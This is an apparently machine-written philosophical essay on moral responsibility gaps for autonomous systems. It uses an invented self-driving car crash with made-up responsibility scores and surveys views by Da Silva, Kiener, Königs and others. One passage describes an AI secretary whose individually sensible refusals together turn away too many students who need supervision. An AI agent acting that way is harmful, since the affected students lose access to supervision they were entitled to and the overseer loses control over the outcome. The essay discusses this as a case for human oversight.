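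Alternative (a) covers cases in which no one is responsible, so the mismatch definition includes those gaps and adds others. Da Silva thinks this broader definition fits the literature better. He points out that even writers who define gaps as cases where "no one" is responsible describe cases in which several people are responsible for some of what happened.

On the mismatch definition, the argument goes the other way:

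1. A gap exists if the responsibility that people bear for a harm falls short of the amount called for.
2. Some harms involving autonomous systems call for a large amount.
3. On the graded reading, people who only partly understand or control a system are only partly responsible for such a harm.
4. In some of these cases, what they bear is less than the amount called for.
5. Therefore, some gaps remain, although they are smaller than they would be if no one bore any responsibility.

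Suppose the crash with the stopped truck calls for 0.9. The table uses two of the rules for combining understanding with control, one that takes the lower score and one that multiplies the scores.

| Rule | Most responsible person | Shortfall from 0.9 | Total for all three people | Shortfall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | None |
| Understanding × control | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

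Even the manager, who has the highest responsibility score, does not come close to 0.9 under either rule. If we may add his responsibility to the driver's and the engineer's, the rule that takes the lower score closes the gap, while the rule that multiplies the scores leaves a small one.

Whether grading shrinks a gap depends on where the threshold reading sets its thresholds. If they are 0.7 for understanding and 0.5 for control, no one is responsible and the gap is the full 0.9, so grading reduces it to 0.4 or 0.55. But if both are 0.5, the manager is responsible without qualification, and grading his responsibility creates a gap where the threshold reading had none. A defender of the threshold could find a similar shortfall in how much blame the manager deserves, but would not call it a shortfall in responsibility.

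### Adding people's responsibility together

Köhler, Roughley and Sauer compare the amount of responsibility called for with what people bear "individually", so the total across people is irrelevant on their definition. Da Silva's phrase "collection of persons" allows for combining people's responsibility, but he gives no rule for doing so.

A harm does not come with a fixed amount of responsibility to share out, but people often talk as if it did, which makes it tempting to add up different people's degrees of responsibility. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the assumption of a fixed amount the "pie fallacy". Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, illustrates the mistake with two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, when either bullet would have been fatal. Each assassin is fully but not solely responsible for the death, and neither can use the other's involvement as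 an excuse. Counting full responsibility as 1, their degrees add up to 2, which would be impossible if they were shares of a single fixed amount.

Avoiding the pie fallacy doesn't strictly rule out adding up people's degrees of responsibility. Kaiserman's principle is that a person's degree of responsibility depends only on facts about that person, the outcome, and the relations between them. A person's height also depends only on facts about that person, and heights can be added. But the total is no use for some purposes, such as working out whether anyone in a group can reach a high shelf.

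There are good reasons to think that degrees of responsibility don't simply add up across people either. If they did, nine salespeople with a score of 0.1 each would supply the whole 0.9, and a carmaker could close a responsibility gap by involving more people who knew almost nothing. Adding degrees would also conflict with the tracing condition, which requires one person with the relevant understanding.

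The totals also depend on the choice of scale. Squaring every score, including the 0.9, leaves everyone in the same order. Under the rule that takes the lower score, the three people then have 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, which add up to 0.43, while the amount called for becomes 0.81. Their total exceeded the amount called for before squaring and now falls well short of it, although nothing about the crash has changed. The manager's score alone falls short on either scale, because 0.5 is less than 0.9 and 0.25 is less than 0.81. So if the scores are only ranks, they can be compared individually but not meaningfully added.

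Addition seems more natural when people's actions have to combine to cause a harm. In another version of Kiener's example, the victim dies only because both bullets hit. The truck crash is similar, since it required both a car that failed to brake and a driver who looked away. But Kiener warns against confusing partly causing an outcome with causing part of it. Each assassin partly causes the whole death, because a death can't be divided into parts. Likewise, a shortfall of 0.4 doesn't mean no one is responsible for 40 per cent of the truck driver's injuries.

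When it takes bullets from two assassins to kill a victim, it isn't clear that each assassin is less responsible for the death. Kiener, following the philosopher Sara Bernstein, says this depends on what causation is. If causing something means supplying energy, each assassin supplies less of what the death required. If it means making a difference, each one matters more, because the victim would have lived if either had held fire.

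### The ferry disaster

A ferry disaster suggests that many minor failings may not add up to one serious one. On 6 March 1987, a ferry that had left port with its bow doors open sank in the English Channel, and nearly 200 people drowned. Da Silva recounts how the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the case to show that responsibility can fall short. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy and had poor routines for checking and management. Yet the courts penalised no one as severely as the disaster seemed to warrant, because they could not find individuals seriously enough at fault.

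Suppose a dozen employees each had a responsibility score of 0.1. Their total of 1.2 would be more than enough for most disasters, but people would probably still feel that something was missing. They seem to want someone who was seriously at fault, and a court can't meet that demand by dividing a manslaughter conviction among people who each bear a small share of responsibility.

The trial is weak evidence about moral responsibility, though. Prosecutors had to prove what each defendant knew, and poor communication within the company made it hard to show that they had heard about earlier sailings with the doors open. Someone may also have been responsible for the poor communication itself, and that person's responsibility might have been high even if nobody could prove it in court.

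Pettit proposes holding the company itself responsible. This would help with the truck crash, because the carmaker had both the engineer's test report and the manager's data on drivers. If the company scored 0.9 for both understanding and control, the gap would close under the lower-score rule and shrink to 0.09 under the product rule. But philosophers dispute whether a company can understand anything beyond what its members understand. Da Silva adds that a company can't feel pain, so it may be a poor target for people who want someone to suffer punishment.

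Some gaps don't come from partial understanding. Da Silva also discusses Pettit's case of a three-person committee at an employee-owned firm, deciding whether to cut pay to fund new safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority approves each of three points. If each member rejects a different point, every point passes by two votes to one, and the committee imposes a cut that all three oppose. Each member may have understood everything, so grading their understanding can't explain or reduce the gap. It seems more promising to ask whether they should have accepted that way of voting.

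### What determines the amount called for

The figure of 0.9 is invented, and the mismatch definition is only as clear as our grounds for choosing such a figure. Da Silva relies on robust intuitions, which have to be more than a strong wish to blame someone. He points out that a person who loses their home in a storm may have that wish, but there is no responsibility gap if everyone took all reasonable precautions.

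One possible standard is the responsibility a fully informed human would bear for doing the same thing. Himmelreich's third condition suggests this comparison, although he uses it only to ask whether the human would be responsible at all. Someone who saw the truck, knew that the car would not brake, and let it drive on would score 1 for both understanding and control. With a small allowance for panic, the responsibility called for might be 0.9.

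On this standard, partial understanding always leaves a remainder unless it reaches the amount called for. Since no one's control can exceed 1,

understanding × control ≤ lower of the two ≤ understanding.

A person's degree of responsibility therefore cannot exceed their degree of understanding, however much control they have. Even if the engineer could have stopped the release herself, her understanding of 0.8 would leave 0.1 of the 0.9 unfilled.

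But it is odd to judge a crash as if somebody had known things that nobody involved knew. How much responsibility the crash warrants depends on what we assume the imagined human driver knew. If that driver had no chance to see the truck in thick fog, the driver has an excuse, and the crash warrants much less responsibility.

Alternatively, less responsibility could be called for when the people involved could have known less. If the manager had read the full test report, he would have scored 0.7 under the lower-score rule and 0.56 under the product rule. If we score his responsibility by what he actually understood, he falls short of those amounts by 0.2 and 0.21 respectively. If we instead score it by what he could have understood, there is no shortfall.

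Using the same standard on both sides guarantees that result, because it compares the manager's score with itself and so can never leave a remainder. Under the mismatch definition, the amount of responsibility called for must be determined independently of how much people can bear. Da Silva relies on intuition for this amount, which he compares with leading theories of responsibility. Those theories are also unsettled. As Oimann and Tollon (2024) note, philosophers still debate the proper methods and content of responsibility theory. Da Silva recognises that a mismatch can be a reason to revise the theory.

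Lowering the amount of understanding that responsibility requires needn't reward a company for building a car that nobody could understand. A manager can fully understand that nobody can predict what the car will do, which is probably the most important fact about it, and he can be highly responsible for releasing it anyway.

For blame, it is more plausible that the amount called for falls when people could have known less. The bereaved may understandably want more blame than anyone deserves, but that doesn't show that someone at fault has been overlooked. The hardest cases are those in which people together knew enough to foresee the harm, but none of them could reasonably have combined what they knew. If the engineer had been unable to see the customer data and the manager unable to see the test report, the crash would have been foreseeable to the company but not to any person in it. A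 real gap seems most likely in such a case, and the next question would be who had decided to keep the two documents apart.

### Ordinary carelessness

Most harms involving autonomous systems may not leave a responsibility gap. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, discusses Peter Königs, who calls such gaps a "philosophical mirage". For Königs, a gap requires that no one be responsible, that the system's autonomy be the reason, and that the harm not result from carelessness or malice. He thinks most supposed examples do not meet the last condition. Champagne (2025) notes that Königs still grants that autonomous robots create gaps in some cases.

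The truck crash supports Königs's view. The manager, at least, was careless because he ignored the warning in the summary, so there is no gap on the absence definition.

On the mismatch definition, carelessness may not be enough to close the gap, since people usually deserve less blame for it than for deliberate harm. But a careless act also seems to call for less blame. Someone who insists that the truck crash calls for 0.9 needs to explain why carelessness should attract that much blame.

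Da Silva objects that small changes can produce cases in which no one was careless enough. He imagines several people in a garage workshop building separate parts of a program that diagnoses cancer. They are too loosely connected to count as an organisation, and their individual failings don't add up to full responsibility for the program's false alarms. This could happen, but it is a much narrower problem than the one Matthias described, and it partly depends on the assumption that false alarms call for that much responsibility.

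### Full answerability and partial blame

Kiener denies that harms from AI leave too few people responsible. He thinks they leave too many. By "responsible" he means morally answerable, so that others can properly ask a person to explain and justify their conduct. In his view, it is enough for this that a person

- caused the harm, and
- had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

A person can owe others an account of a harm without being at fault for it. Kiener takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents further. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if all he can say is that he did his best.

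Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on still bears on what we should do afterwards. Someone who can't take their children to the beach as promised should take them another day, or at least apologise. Likewise, a driver who tried to avoid hitting anyone and failed should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

According to Kiener, this kind of answerability doesn't come in degrees. How much a person contributed may affect how strongly they are obliged to answer and whom the victims should approach first. The driver in the truck crash scored only 0.3 for understanding and may deserve little blame, but both the driver and the manager still have to answer to the injured person. If the responsibility called for is answerability, the graded reading leaves no gap here.

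The engineer's position is less clear. She had an obligation to guard against crashes, but she had warned of the fault, so she hardly caused this one. Kiener's conditions may therefore not make her answerable for it, even though she could explain it best. He treats answering for a harm as separate from being able to explain it in detail.

The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects this kind of answerability. He holds that people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, and the unlucky lorry driver's judgement was faultless. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* repeats Kiener's reply that people can respond to the reasons against a harm by taking precautions beforehand, even if they have no chance to respond during the accident.

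That reply explains why it makes sense to question the lorry driver, but it doesn't show that an answer is all the family can reasonably want. If a dozen people each explain that they were careful, the family has answers but still nobody to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight* accepts a similar limit, since its argument establishes that somebody owes an account but does not settle who should pay compensation.

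### Closing different gaps separately

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the responsibility gap into four problems with different causes. The difference between answers and blame is part of this broader point. The last column applies each problem to the invented crash, with a few added details.

| Gap | What is missing | The stopped-truck crash |
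|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | The manager deserves some blame, but perhaps less than the injury seems to call for |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The engineer can explain the fault if the company lets her |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | The agency that approved the car relied on a private firm's tests and can't explain them |
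| Active responsibility | People who know their duties to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil them | The driver had stopped watching, and the manager hadn't asked about the warning |

A company could nearly close the gap in moral accountability by publishing the engineer's report, without making anyone more blameworthy. Better training might reduce the gap in active responsibility before any crash occurred. More understanding helps somewhat with each problem, but it may help a lot with one and hardly at all with another.

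Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the four gaps are connected, and that fixing one often requires attention to the others. If people can usually avoid blame, for example, they have less reason to be careful. Da Silva accepts that these are real problems but thinks treating them as a single problem is confusing, since they have different causes and solutions. Tools that make an AI system easier to explain could improve public accountability without reducing the shortfall in blame.

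Da Silva is right that a single score for the responsibility gap would hide these differences. But his definition can accommodate several of them if the amount called for refers to something specific, such as blame or explanation. The investigator of the truck crash might find a shortfall of 0.4 in blame and almost none in explanation.

### Gaps in control

A complete account of who deserves blame may not make an autonomous machine any safer. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that responsibility gaps do not exist. In their view, some harms from these machines are blameless, and the appropriate blame for the others is indirect and falls on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is that some machines pose more risk than is morally acceptable, which they call a control gap.

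Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument seems to leave no blame unaccounted for. If the manager deserves 0.5 and no one deserves more, then 0.5 is the appropriate amount of blame, and none is missing. A defender of the mismatch definition has to say that a harm can warrant more blame than anyone deserves. This is the same dispute as the one over what determines the appropriate amount, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have the stronger case as far as blame is concerned.

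Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) go further in *Artificial agents* and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. They describe a control gap as a discrepancy between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or emulate. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) is less dismissive and proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

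Responsibility gaps and control gaps can each occur without the other. A manager who understood every fault in a dangerous car and released it anyway would be highly responsible for the resulting crashes, so there would be no responsibility gap, but the control gap would be enormous. A very safe car that nobody understood well could have no control gap, yet after a rare crash people might find no one to blame.

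In the invented example, a speed cap would have cut the chance of a serious crash in the car's first year from 60 to 10 per cent. If 10 per cent was an acceptable risk, the cap would have closed the control gap regardless of how much the manager understood. Control gaps therefore also have a threshold and a scale, because a car's risk is either acceptable or not, and an unacceptable risk can exceed the limit by a little or a lot.

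*Anticipatory Human Oversight* applies this approach to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. In one example, the head of a research group has an AI secretary that declines meetings for her. Each refusal is sensible, but over a week the secretary turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision. She can't review every message without losing the benefit of having a secretary. Instead, she sets priorities and limits beforehand, specifies when the agent must consult her, checks the overall pattern, and revises her instructions. If nobody can properly oversee an agent this way, the paper recommends delaying the agent's use.

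These arrangements make harm less likely, but they can't eliminate it. If the research head's instructions fail to protect a student, she may still have to explain herself to the student, who may ask whether she was to blame.

### When a remainder needs filling

In *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva argues that even a genuine gap may not need filling. By filling a gap, he means getting someone who is not fully responsible to do what responsibility would normally require, such as paying compensation or apologising. He proposes that someone should fill a gap if

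1. it arises in circumstances that threaten more than trivial harm;
2. it is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise;
3. it is possible to address the harm;
4. doing so would achieve some good that responsibility exists to provide;
5. there are reasons to call on a particular person to do it; and
6. there is no other way to achieve that good.

The conditions give different answers for different parts of the remainder. Suppose driver assistance prevents more injuries than it causes, which is a reason to allow it despite the occasional gap. If insurance already covers all the medical costs of the injured person in the truck, the sixth condition fails, and nobody has to take on extra responsibility for paying them. But an insurer's apology would mean very little, so the head of the carmaker might be the right person to apologize, even if she had never heard of the fault.

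She can't work out how much to do from a shortfall of 0.4. Compensation can come in parts, but she can't sensibly offer part of an apology. The size of the shortfall is at most a rough guide to how much is missing, and the injured person's needs are a better guide to what somebody should do about it.

Blame is the hardest part of a responsibility gap to fill. Da Silva draws on the philosopher David Enoch, who thinks people can take responsibility for something after the event but can't choose to accept blame. Kiener, as Da Silva reports, poses a related dilemma about executives and commanders. They can't become blameworthy by volunteering if they weren't already, and if they were, there was no gap to fill. A carmaker's head who resigned over the crash might satisfy the public, but resigning would not make her deserve blame.

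Some gaps may be worth keeping. According to Da Silva, the philosopher John Danaher argues that people should sometimes delegate tragic choices to machines, such as, perhaps, which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Somebody will suffer whatever the decision, but a machine feels no anguish about it. If no one is responsible for the result, Danaher thinks that may be an acceptable drawback. The truck crash involved no such dilemma, since a lower speed limit would have prevented most of the danger.

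The remaining blame could also fall on the wrong person. A carmaker might ask the driver to "take responsibility" for it, because the driver is the easiest to find and has already admitted looking away. That would make the driver a moral crumple zone. Da Silva's fifth condition offers some protection, because being at the wheel gives the driver a reason to apologise for looking away, but no reason to accept blame for a fault that only the carmaker knew about.
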